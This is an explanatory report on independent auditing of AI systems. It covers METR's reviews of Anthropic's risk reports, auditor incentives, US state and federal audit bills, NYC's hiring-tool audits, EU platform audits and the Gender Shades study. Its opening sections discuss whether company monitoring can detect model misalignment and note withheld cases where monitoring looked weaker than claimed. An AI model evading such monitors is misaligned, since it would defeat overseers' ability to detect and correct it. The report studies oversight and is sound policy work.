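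The omission affected a question readers cared about. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A sensible rule for layered reports is that the public summary must state the same doubts as the confidential version, even when it can't include the same evidence. An Illinois auditor, who will see both versions, could check this.

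### A verdict based on evidence the public can't see

METR's review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) shows how much readers lose when they are told only the verdict. The report concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low as of July. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that METR's best guess was that this conclusion was right. A press release could fairly have reported that an independent evaluator had agreed with the company.

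But METR agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and wasn't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. The reason for the verdict matters because a conclusion based on limited capabilities has to be argued again for a more capable successor, while one based on strong safeguards might carry over.

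METR also discloses the review's limits. It worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describes the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. It made no redactions, and METR changed some wording after the company's comments but none of its conclusions. The criticism is more credible because Anthropic could have blocked it. The review provides weaker reassurance about Anthropic's models, since METR did not itself examine the evidence behind the report.

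METR based part of its judgment on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Knowing this is very useful, but outsiders still can't tell whether the examples were near misses or serious failures. Anthropic could probably have disclosed how many there were, how severe they were and whether it had fixed the cause, without explaining how to evade its monitors.

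METR soon got much deeper access, but more of its evidence was redacted. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes METR's highest-level conclusions about risk, which it could publish freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It did both, and added a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

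Anthropic's reason has some force, because a recipe for faster AI research could increase the very risk that METR was assessing. Withholding the recipe also protects the company's commercial lead. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues for publishing more. Cotra, who works on METR's investigations but wrote in a personal capacity, argues that the science of how humans might lose control of AI is too immature for outsiders to rely on an evaluator's verdict. If evaluators publish their evidence, rival companies can copy safety methods that work, scientists without a stake in faster development can join the debate, and everyone can see which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly to the companies they assess. Cotra accepts that some secrecy is unavoidable. For example, METR's report on the Hugging Face incident described its methods but withheld its prompts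 and code.

The two positions conflict less over safeguards than over research speed. A company can often publish how frequently its monitors miss misbehaviour without helping anyone train a stronger model, so it should need a specific reason to withhold that figure. Details of how AI speeds up the company's research are harder to publish without revealing how it trains its models.

But those details are also the ones that most need outside readers. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about what to make of it. Readers lose little by trusting a competent evaluator's reading of clear evidence, but they need a second reading when experts could reasonably disagree. If the company won't publish that evidence, it should let another evaluator see it and publish a separate conclusion.

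## Who audits, who pays and who checks the auditor

The company that sells an AI system often chooses the auditor and pays the fee, so an auditor who fails the system may lose a client. Suppose the vendor of the résumé tool pays an audit firm $20,000 a year and would normally keep the firm for five years. If a bad verdict in the first year drives the vendor away, the firm loses $80,000 in later fees. If the firm also sells the vendor $100,000 of consulting a year, the total loss is $480,000.

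Letting vendors choose and pay their auditors can affect verdicts even without bribery, because vendors can avoid firms known for being strict, and those firms will shrink. Making the employer pay would help only a little, because an employer that already relies on the tool also hopes it will pass. The applicants have the most to lose from a lenient audit, but they neither choose nor pay the auditor.

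### Evidence from other industries

Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while also selling it consulting. *Outsider Oversight* recounts that many observers partly blame Andersen's fear of losing this lucrative client for accounting that overstated Enron's profits by $1.5 billion. Most of the studies it reviews also suggest that commercial incentives make auditors more lenient. Car owners who can choose their inspector pick a lenient one, and emissions-testing stations that fail cars lose customers. Stations with more chances to sell other services are also more likely to pass cars that should fail. But one study found that the chance to sell other services didn't lower the quality of independent experts' reports for companies facing a takeover.

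The best evidence on how auditors should be paid comes from a two-year randomised trial of environmental audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Auditors reported more accurately when a common pool paid them than when the audited firms did. The trial also assigned the pool-paid auditors to firms at random and had others recheck some of their readings, so pooled pay may not explain all of the difference.

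Familiarity can bias auditors, as money can. In an analysis of nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, inspectors were more lenient with sites they had inspected before. The same could happen to evaluators who work inside AI companies. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo warns that auditors who get a badge and a desk, and enjoy the Friday drinks, find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. But he also thinks auditors mainly need access to people, so keeping them away from staff would leave them with documents they can't interpret.

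### Remedies and what they cost

| Remedy | How it would work | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fee cap | No client supplies more than, say, 10% of an auditor's income | An auditor needs at least ten clients, and there are few frontier developers |
| Consulting ban | The audit firm can't sell the vendor advice or software | Audit fees may rise, and the vendor needs a second firm that understands its tool |
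| Cooling-off period | People can't audit a recent employer, or join an auditee soon after the audit | Fewer qualified people are available |
| Rotation | A different auditor takes over every few years | Each newcomer has to learn the system again |
| Pooled funding | Vendors pay into a fund, which pays the auditors | Somebody has to run the fund and set fair fees |
| Assigned auditors | A regulator picks the auditor from an approved list | The auditor may lack the right specialism |
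| Oversight body | Inspectors re-examine a sample of audits and discipline bad auditors | The inspectors are experts who could otherwise be auditing |

The evidence for rotating auditors is mixed. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires US public companies to change the partner who leads their audit. One study found few benefits, though companies corrected their published accounts more often in the first two years after a change, which suggests that new partners notice old mistakes. Changing the lead auditor but keeping the firm is probably a reasonable compromise for AI too, since a large platform can take months to understand.

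The same Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects financial auditors. Auditors the board could inspect did better work than those it couldn't. Those it couldn't inspect mostly audited foreign companies, so differences between countries may explain part of the gap. *Outsider Oversight* recommends a similar board for AI that could discipline auditors and decide whether to require rotation or ban consulting.

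Where the law requires an audit, the regulator should collect the fees and assign the auditor, because this removes the auditor's main reason to please the vendor. Neither measure works for voluntary audits, since a vendor that dislikes the arrangement can skip the audit. For those, a consulting ban and a three-year, fixed-fee contract that the vendor can't cancel over a finding would at least delay the punishment for a bad verdict.

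### Who does this work

In 2022, Costanza-Chock and colleagues published *Who Audits the Auditors?*, a study of the AI auditing field. They identified 438 people at 189 organisations, interviewed leaders in the field and surveyed 152 people, 56 of whom had worked on an audit. Only 7% of the auditors used a standardised framework and set of tools. When the researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process, seven shared some documentation and four shared results. Fifty-eight percent of contracted auditors and 50% of third-party auditors lacked the technical access they needed, while no internal auditors did.

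Auditors ranked reluctant companies and cost as their biggest barriers. Some interviewees explained the reluctance as a legal strategy, because a company that never looks for discrimination can claim it didn't know.

The survey predates ChatGPT, its sample of auditors was small, and most respondents were American, so its percentages don't describe the field in 2026. There is still no reliable count of AI auditors. Krywko reported in September 2026 that no standard yet defined a rigorous audit of a frontier model, and that it was hard to find enough qualified people. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. For the résumé tool, that might mean a data specialist, a machine-learning engineer and somebody who knows recruitment. A frontier developer has many more roles to match, and it competes with auditors for the people who could fill them.

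### California's two laws

Illinois requires the largest frontier developers to hire an auditor every year from 2028, and other US measures address who may do these audits. Several of these measures use the term independent verification organisation (IVO) for an outside body that a government has recognised as competent to assess AI risks.

| Measure | Status | What an auditor would need |
|---|---|---|
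| California SB 813 | Signed 9 September 2026, with criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Designation as an IVO, which is optional |
| California AB 1405 | Signed the same day, with a registry due by 1 January 2029 | Registration, compulsory for audits the law covers |
| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted in 2026 as a study | Nothing yet |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the US House in July 2026 | A licence for risk assessments but not for compliance audits |
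| Anthropic's draft bill | Leaked in October 2026 | Registration |

StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes the two California laws as a framework for independent audits. The laws regulate auditors but don't require anyone to hire one.

*SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) requires California's Government Operations Agency to decide how auditors apply for IVO status and when they lose it. The agency must look at their technical staff, independence and methods. An IVO may charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. However, the agency only has to "consider" whether applicants meet these criteria, the same verb that weakened the forensic standard for DNA software. It must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers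 know the systems well, but they will help choose the standards for their own employers' auditors.

An earlier version of the law would have created a commission to publish standards for assessing AI systems, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. The final law sets up a way to recognise competent auditors, so even an excellent IVO could have no official threshold to apply. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under these standards counts as relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. This gives companies some reason to buy an audit without making them immune from liability.

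From 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who offers, sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" to register first (text in CalMatters' *AB 1405*, 2026). A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. Auditors don't have to take an exam to register, but they must describe their services and submit their operating procedure, including the standards they use and the basis for any claims about the procedure's accuracy.

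The conduct rules are stricter. Auditors can't evaluate their own work, and a firm can't assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, was an employee of the auditee with a material role in the subject of the audit. Each report must describe what the auditor didn't assess and any material gaps in access. This is better than the Illinois act, which lets a report leave out refused requests. However, California's auditors give the report to the auditee rather than the public.

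Lawmakers also weakened the rule on auditors taking jobs with the companies they audit. Early drafts would have barred this for 12 months after an audit, but the final law bars auditors from seeking or accepting such a job only while the audit is under way. An auditor could therefore sign a favourable report and accept an offer from the same company days later. A secret understanding about the job before the report might break the general rule on conflicts of interest, but it would be hard to prove.

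Accountants satisfy most of the independence and reporting rules by following their own profession's standards, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints about them. Those standards require competence, but they were written mainly with financial work in mind. The agency may investigate other auditors when someone reports misconduct, and can remove offenders from the registry after giving them a chance to respond. Complaints are a poor substitute for routine inspections, because the people harmed by a lenient audit may never see the report.

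### Virginia and the federal bills

Virginia's HB 797 directed a legislative commission to study licensing for independent verification organizations (IVOs) and recommend a law. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for such laws, expects legislators to consider a bill in early 2027. It also calls California's registration scheme licensing, which overstates what registration involves.

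A US House discussion draft from June 2026 would have had a federal centre license IVOs, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* explains. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported some industry opposition to the draft's auditing rules. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, kept the licences. It went to two House committees on 23 July, the last action listed in LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) as of September. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

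The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out two kinds of audit. A large frontier developer, with at least $1 billion in AI development spending and over $50 million in revenue across three years, would hire a third party every year to check whether it followed its own safety framework. That auditor would need relevant expertise but no licence. A very large developer, with at least $10 billion in spending and over $5 billion in revenue, would also hire a licensed IVO to judge whether the framework was good enough. Company promises and state laws have mostly left out this second, substantive audit.

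IVOs would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. They could lose their licence if a model they had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless they had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. This gives an IVO a strong reason to report bad news, but also a reason to protect itself by recommending every precaution it can think of. The newsletter Policy Gradients supports the bill because it relies on specialists instead of writing detailed technical standards into law.

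Anthropic's draft bill would regulate evaluators much more lightly. They would have to register with the Commerce Department and report any imminent risk to it within 72 hours, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The bill would also override some state laws on third-party evaluation. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI objected that, without licences, auditors would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Hashim, in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026), judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

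Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for a "qualified independent evaluator", but according to Hashim, the company's draft bill would let evaluators certify themselves. Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the draft didn't include everything the company wanted in law. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) answered that circulating a bill means asking for what is in it. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the wording on state laws, but that change alone wouldn't require evaluators to be licensed.

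The California laws, the FRONTIER Act's compliance audits and Anthropic's draft all let the auditee pay the auditor. The three bills that spell out the terms all forbid payment that depends on the result. This ban prevents a bonus for a clean report, but an auditor can still lose next year's contract over a critical one.

### Should auditors need a licence?

Licensing can keep out incompetent auditors and gives dishonest ones something to lose. *Outsider Oversight* found some form of accreditation in every scheme it surveyed where the auditee chose and paid a third-party auditor. Bullock's warning about cheap, undemanding checks fits what happened with car inspections.

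The main practical objection is that nobody has agreed what a competent AI auditor must be able to do. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that evaluations that measure what assessors intend are notoriously hard to build. The California Chamber of Commerce called even a registry premature at a hearing on AB 1405, arguing that without clear standards it would encourage questionable audits and "breed distrust" (Citizen Portal). The head of the Transparency Coalition considered the bill a good first step. In a 2022 survey, people in the field ranked accrediting auditors among their lowest priorities for regulation.

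Licensing could also exclude journalists and academics, who test systems without the company's consent. ProPublica had no licence when it audited COMPAS. On a plain reading, AB 1405 wouldn't stop a reporter from sending paired résumés to a hiring tool, because that tests the tool's outputs rather than the vendor's internal controls. The law is less clear about an academic who studies whether those controls satisfy California's employment rules. The legislature's summary mentions an exemption only for accountants, so the agency should clarify this by regulation.

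A sensible rule would require auditors to hold a licence if companies use their reports to satisfy a legal duty, and let anyone without one test a system and publish the results. Licences could be provisional at first, with inspectors reviewing finished audits until there is enough experience to write a useful licensing exam.

### Protecting researchers who audit without consent

Permission to publish does not help researchers much if a company can threaten to sue them. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist order to New York University researchers who were studying its advertising algorithm, and the German group AlgorithmWatch received legal threats from Instagram. Companies can also obstruct researchers by, for example, putting data behind a paywall or forbidding automated collection in their terms of service.

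Auditors in the United States have worried particularly about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A journalist interviewed for the 2022 field scan said legal risk was probably the biggest barrier to collecting data automatically. Christian Sandvig, who helped name the algorithm audit, and other researchers challenged the law in court. In 2020, in *Sandvig v. Barr*, a federal court held that research into algorithmic discrimination doesn't violate the Act. The Supreme Court narrowed the Act the following year in *Van Buren v. United States*, but left open whether terms of service can make access unauthorised. A company may still sue for breach of contract.

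A legal safe harbour could protect researchers who collect only the data they need, avoid harming users and tell the company about dangerous flaws before publishing. Companies reasonably worry that someone harvesting personal data could pose as a researcher, which is a reason to set conditions on data handling. But protection shouldn't be limited to universities, because that would exclude the journalists and civil society groups who do many audits. AB 1405 protects employees who report their audit firm's misconduct, but not a reporter whom a vendor threatens to sue.

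### Who fixes a finding, and who checks

Auditees can ignore even an independent auditor. In the 2022 survey, 80% of auditors had recommended changes that the auditee didn't make. Of the 43 who answered a question about unmet needs, 28 lacked a commitment from auditees to fix problems within a set time, and 23 lacked the power to require changes before a system's release.

AB 1405 requires auditors to suggest measures for each deficiency where appropriate, but its reporting rules don't oblige the company to adopt them. The FRONTIER Act goes further by making would-be IVOs explain how they will prescribe corrections and check that the developer carries them out. In a voluntary audit, the contract should settle this before testing starts, while the vendor doesn't yet know which findings will be expensive. For the résumé tool, the plan might be:

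| Finding | Who fixes it | Deadline | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First names change results | The vendor's head of product | Before the licence renewal in June | The auditor, using 1,000 new pairs |
| Scanned résumés score zero | Recruiters read scans themselves until the vendor repairs the extractor | Same day for recruiters, 30 days for the vendor | The auditor, using archived scans |
| Past applicants may have lost interviews | The employer's head of recruitment reviews rejections near the cut-off | 60 days | The auditor, using a random sample |

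The third row is easy to forget, but repairing the tool doesn't help anyone it has already rejected. If the vendor misses a deadline, the employer should stop using the affected part of the tool without waiting for another meeting.

The original auditor knows the problem best and can usually do the retest, but it shouldn't design the repair, because it would then be judging its own work. It should also retest the other criteria in case the repair has broken something else. If the auditor has become too close to the vendor, a second firm can repeat the test using the published methods.

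The plan also needs to limit retests, because a tool that is still faulty may eventually pass by luck, as it can when a vendor keeps repeating its own tests. The auditor should therefore pool all results for the same version and start a new count only when the vendor can show what it has changed.

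## What past audits have achieved

New York City has required audits of hiring software since 2023, and the European Union requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms. Both schemes have run long enough to show some results. Two researchers published a much smaller audit of face-analysis software in 2018, without any company asking for it, and that audit has the clearest record of changing products.

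### New York City's hiring-tool law

Under Local Law 144, an employer in New York City may use certain automated hiring or promotion tools only if an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The city passed the law in late 2021, and the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it in July 2023. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The employer must post a summary on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Candidates may ask for another kind of assessment, but the employer doesn't have to offer one unless another law, such as disability law, requires it. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, but the law doesn't specify whether a violation means one tool, one job posting or one applicant.

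For a tool that gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss a large gap among the top scorers. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply and half of each group scores above the median, the impact ratio is 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the top 100, and 70 of them are men, women get interviews at 0.43 times the rate of men.

The employer decides whether the law applies to its tool. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could therefore buy the same résumé tool, and only the one that treats the score as decisive would need an audit. The other could maintain that its recruiters give the cover letter equal weight, and a rejected applicant would have no formal way to challenge that.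 For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 auditors and other experts on the law. Those who knew how the city had drafted it blamed lobbying by vendors and large employers for the narrow definition.

### What employers published

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audits in late 2023, as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed employers to ask about any audits the students had missed.

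| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 of the 391 employers had posted both. The other 380 did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools, some may have decided that their tools weren't covered, and some may have emailed the notice to candidates after they applied. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell whether the rest are breaking the law. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not reflect employers of other workers, such as warehouse staff.

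Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, but auditors told the interviewers that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down an audit with low ratios for two groups before the students began searching, though possibly because it had stopped using the tool.

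An employer can save money by hiding a bad result. One continuing violation costs at most $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help rejected applicants win a much larger discrimination case. The federal government's retreat from disparate-impact rules in 2026 may weaken this motive, but private and state claims remain. If employers must publish evidence against themselves but can decide whether the law covers them, they will mostly publish favourable results.

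*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) examines a later and larger collection, whose results look worse. It covers 116 audits, in 44 reports, that employers and vendors had published by November 2024. The researchers spent hundreds of hours searching and found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8.

This is more consistent with the earlier count than it seems, because one study counted ratios and the other counted audits. A full audit has 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity and 14 for the combinations. If low ratios occurred at random at the earlier rate of nine in 386, about 42% of such audits would still contain at least one. An employer can truthfully report that nearly all of its ratios are good while one group does badly. All the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found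 involved race, alone or combined with sex.

### How good the New York audits were

Missing data is the most serious weakness in these audits. In 83% of them, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several, these applicants far outnumbered the rest. The city's rules forbid auditors to guess, so they leave these people out of the ratios and report how many there were.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing people could matter. If a group has n known applicants, of whom s passed, and x applicants didn't state their group, the group's true selection rate lies between:

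s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x)

The lower figure applies if all the people whose group is unknown belonged to this group and failed, and the upper one if they all belonged to it and passed. In the earlier example, 130 of group B's 500 applicants passed the résumé tool, and group A's selection rate was 30%. If another 400 applicants hadn't stated their group, group B's selection rate could be anywhere from 14% to 59%, and its impact ratio from 0.48 to 1.96.

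On this calculation, 70% of the published ratios could really have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all come from a single group. When they assumed that the missing applicants were divided among groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. Auditors could easily narrow the range by also reporting how many of the missing applicants passed, which is already in the tool's records. If 100 of the 400 passed and group A's rate were still 30%, group B's ratio would lie between 0.54 and 1.28.

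Other problems made some audits nearly worthless as evidence about a particular employer:

- About 16% of the reports used test data rather than records of real applicants. Some of this data consisted of scores from a random-number function, which can't show how a tool treats anyone.
- Auditors may pool data from several employers that use the same tool. Reports on HireVue tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to share some of the same results, and readers often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit.
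- In 54% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1. This should be impossible, because the rules define the ratio by comparison with the group selected most often.
- Some employers posted the new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results. The researchers found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

The interviews help explain the poor quality. The law puts duties on employers, but vendors usually hold the data and don't have to share it. One auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor to get what the audit needed. Auditors also found that some people in the field still guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, despite the ban. One client with no data on sex assumed half its applicants were women because half of Americans are.

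The rules leave auditors a lot of freedom. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that an auditor may exclude some periods of historical data if the report discloses this. An auditor told Groves and colleagues that someone acting in bad faith could easily "pick rows that would give stellar results". Auditors also disagreed about their independence. Some thought they could both advise and audit a client, while others refused to do both. Some early audits came from another department of the same employer.

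### The Comptroller's audit of the enforcers

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department's enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The department mostly waited for complaints, but complaining was difficult. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached the department. One operator told the caller to take the complaint to the employer it was about. A low number of complaints is therefore not evidence that employers are complying.

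The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, none of them proven, involving issues such as the quality of the audits and the auditors' independence. The department had not followed its written procedures for these reviews or consulted the city's technology office, though it could have. Researchers had already identified all 32 companies as having published audits, so the figures don't cover employers that published none.

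*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that the department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and blamed limited resources for its reliance on complaints. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better complaint handling and demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to look for violations without a complaint, to study why there were so few complaints, or to fully investigate the problems the Comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, which sells audits under the law and so would benefit from stricter enforcement.

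The department's refusal undermined much of what it had promised. Applicants can't easily complain about a tool that the employer hasn't disclosed, so an enforcer that acts only on complaints will miss the employers that disclose the least.

The city's approach changed in 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The department has also gained budget, staff and a research and analytics division, and has made algorithmic decisions one of its priorities. Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools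 affect employees.

More staff could fix the misrouted complaints and careless reviews, but they couldn't make an employer replace a tool that has a bad ratio, because the law doesn't require it.

Local Law 144 has still had some effects. It created a market for auditors and put more than a hundred audits in public view, where almost none existed before. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it complied with the law by not using automated hiring tools for jobs in New York City, though it used them more widely elsewhere. Some auditors found that clients began to document their systems properly and gave more staff a say in how the company used AI. But nobody can tell from this evidence whether the law has reduced discrimination, because the public doesn't know which employers use the tools, and the audits often leave out the applicants who matter most.

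### Yearly audits of very large platforms

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as YouTube and TikTok, to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the company meets its duties under the Act, including acting on reports of illegal content, keeping a public archive of advertisements, and assessing the risks that its service creates. The audit also covers any codes of conduct the company has signed under the Act.

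Auditors have far stronger powers than in New York. The company must give them access to all relevant data and premises and answer their questions. The company still chooses the audit firm, but the firm can't have sold it other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, can't audit it for more than ten years in a row, and can't accept a fee that depends on the result.

The audit ends in one of three opinions:

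- A positive opinion means that the company complied.
- "Positive with comments", the Act's version of a qualified opinion, means that the company complied but the auditor recommends improvements.
- A negative opinion means that the company didn't comply.

The auditor also reaches a conclusion on each duty, and under the Commission's detailed rules a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. A platform that fails one narrow duty can therefore get the same overall opinion as one that fails most of them. The separate conclusions are more useful to journalists and users because they show what went wrong.

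Unless the opinion is positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a deadline. The company then has a month to adopt a report that explains how it will carry out those measures or justifies doing something else. It must publish the audit and its own report within three months of receiving the audit. It may remove confidential material from the public versions, but the Commission gets the complete ones. This is better than the arrangement in Illinois, where officials are entitled only to the redacted report.

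Companies published the first reports in late 2024. Large accounting firms did much of the work. EY audited Meta and Google, and KPMG audited TikTok. Holistic AI audited Wikipedia and was also one of the two most common auditors in Gerchick and colleagues' New York collection.

For recommender systems, which choose the posts and videos a user sees, the Act requires platforms to explain the main factors behind their recommendations and to offer at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling the user. An auditor can test this by reading the explanation, switching to the other option and checking that personal data no longer affects the feed. Platforms must also assess whether their recommendations contribute to broad risks, such as harm to children or to elections, and take reasonable measures against them. The Act sets no number for "reasonable", and auditors receive from each company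 the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. An auditor may therefore confirm that a company wrote a risk assessment and followed it without learning whether its measures made children safer.

Auditors may also decline to give an opinion on part of the audit if they explain why they couldn't reach one. In the first round, some withheld conclusions on duties that the Commission was already investigating. Audit firms have good reason to avoid contradicting a regulator, but this left the public without an independent view on the most disputed questions. These auditors could at least have published their test results and left the legal conclusions to the Commission.

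It is hard to show which of the Commission's actions resulted from the audits. Its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for misleading blue check marks, a poor advertising archive and obstructing researchers' access to data. The Commission had opened the investigation in December 2023 and announced preliminary findings in July 2024, before companies published any audit reports. The audits therefore didn't prompt the case, though they may have informed its later stages.

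The Act also applied to all the largest platforms at about the same time, so they can't be compared with a similar group that wasn't audited. If a platform improved its advertising archive in 2025, it may have been following the auditor's recommendation, trying to avoid a fine or carrying out plans it already had.

### An audit nobody asked for

In *Gender Shades* (2018), the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that labels a face as male or female. They suspected that it worked worse for women with darker skin, but existing test sets had too few photographs of them to check. So they collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and labelled each by sex and skin type.

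"Gender Shades" tested how well products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ classified gender from photographs of faces in 2017, using the same access as any customer. The products misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but between 20.8% and 34.7% of darker-skinned women. Each product's average accuracy had hidden this gap because most of the errors were on darker-skinned women.

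Buolamwini and Gebru told the companies their results before publication, then publicly named the companies. All three released new versions of their products within months. In August 2018, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested the new versions on the same photographs, along with products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't covered. They published the results the following year in *Actionable Auditing*.

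| Company | Named in the first audit | Error on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

These figures don't describe current software. The photographs included 271 darker-skinned women, so Microsoft's new version got about four of them wrong and Amazon's got 85. Chance can't explain a difference that large. IBM had tested its own new version on a similar set of photographs and measured an error rate of about 3.5%. The researchers measured nearly five times that, which is a good reason for someone other than the vendor to do the retest.

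The comparison between named and unnamed companies is the best evidence that the audit caused the improvements, but companies weren't randomly assigned to be named. There are no 2017 figures for Amazon and Kairos, so their products may also have improved by 2018, from an even worse start. Microsoft, IBM and Face++ may have been working on better software before they heard from the researchers. They also knew which photographs to expect, and could have improved more on faces like these than on faces in general. Amazon objected that the researchers hadn't used the latest version of its product.

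Still, the timing and size of the changes make it likely that the audit at least sped up the companies' improvements. IBM and Microsoft responded directly to the findings, and the three named companies improved most for the group the audit had shown they were failing.

Better accuracy may not have been what the people in the photographs needed, since a government can still use a face-analysis product that works equally well on everyone to track its critics. In June 2020, during protests over police violence, IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition and Amazon suspended police use of its product. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire the feature that predicted a person's gender. *Gender Shades* had helped make the technology controversial, but so had years of campaigning and several wrongful arrests, and nobody can separate their effects.

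### Why the smallest audit has the clearest result

| | Local Law 144 | Digital Services Act | *Gender Shades* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | A fixed formula with no pass mark | Many legal duties, often without a threshold | Error rates by group, with no pass mark |
| Access | Whatever the employer and vendor provide | A legal right to data, premises and answers | The same as any customer |
| Publication | A summary on the employer's website | A public version, with the full report for the Commission | Full results, with the companies' names |
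| Consequences | Fines for having no audit, none for a bad result | The company must fix problems or explain why not, and the Commission can fine it up to 6% of worldwide turnover | Damage to reputation |
| Evidence of change | One employer chose not to use such tools for jobs in the city | Hard to separate from the Commission's own pressure | Large improvements at all three named companies |

Buolamwini and Gebru had no legal powers and the least access, yet the evidence that an audit changed products is strongest for theirs. Their findings were easy to understand and ranked competitors on the same test, and the companies could fix the problem without changing their business. A New York employer with an impact ratio of 0.6 is not ranked against other employers in this way, because the city keeps no central list of audits and another employer's ratio may be based on different data.

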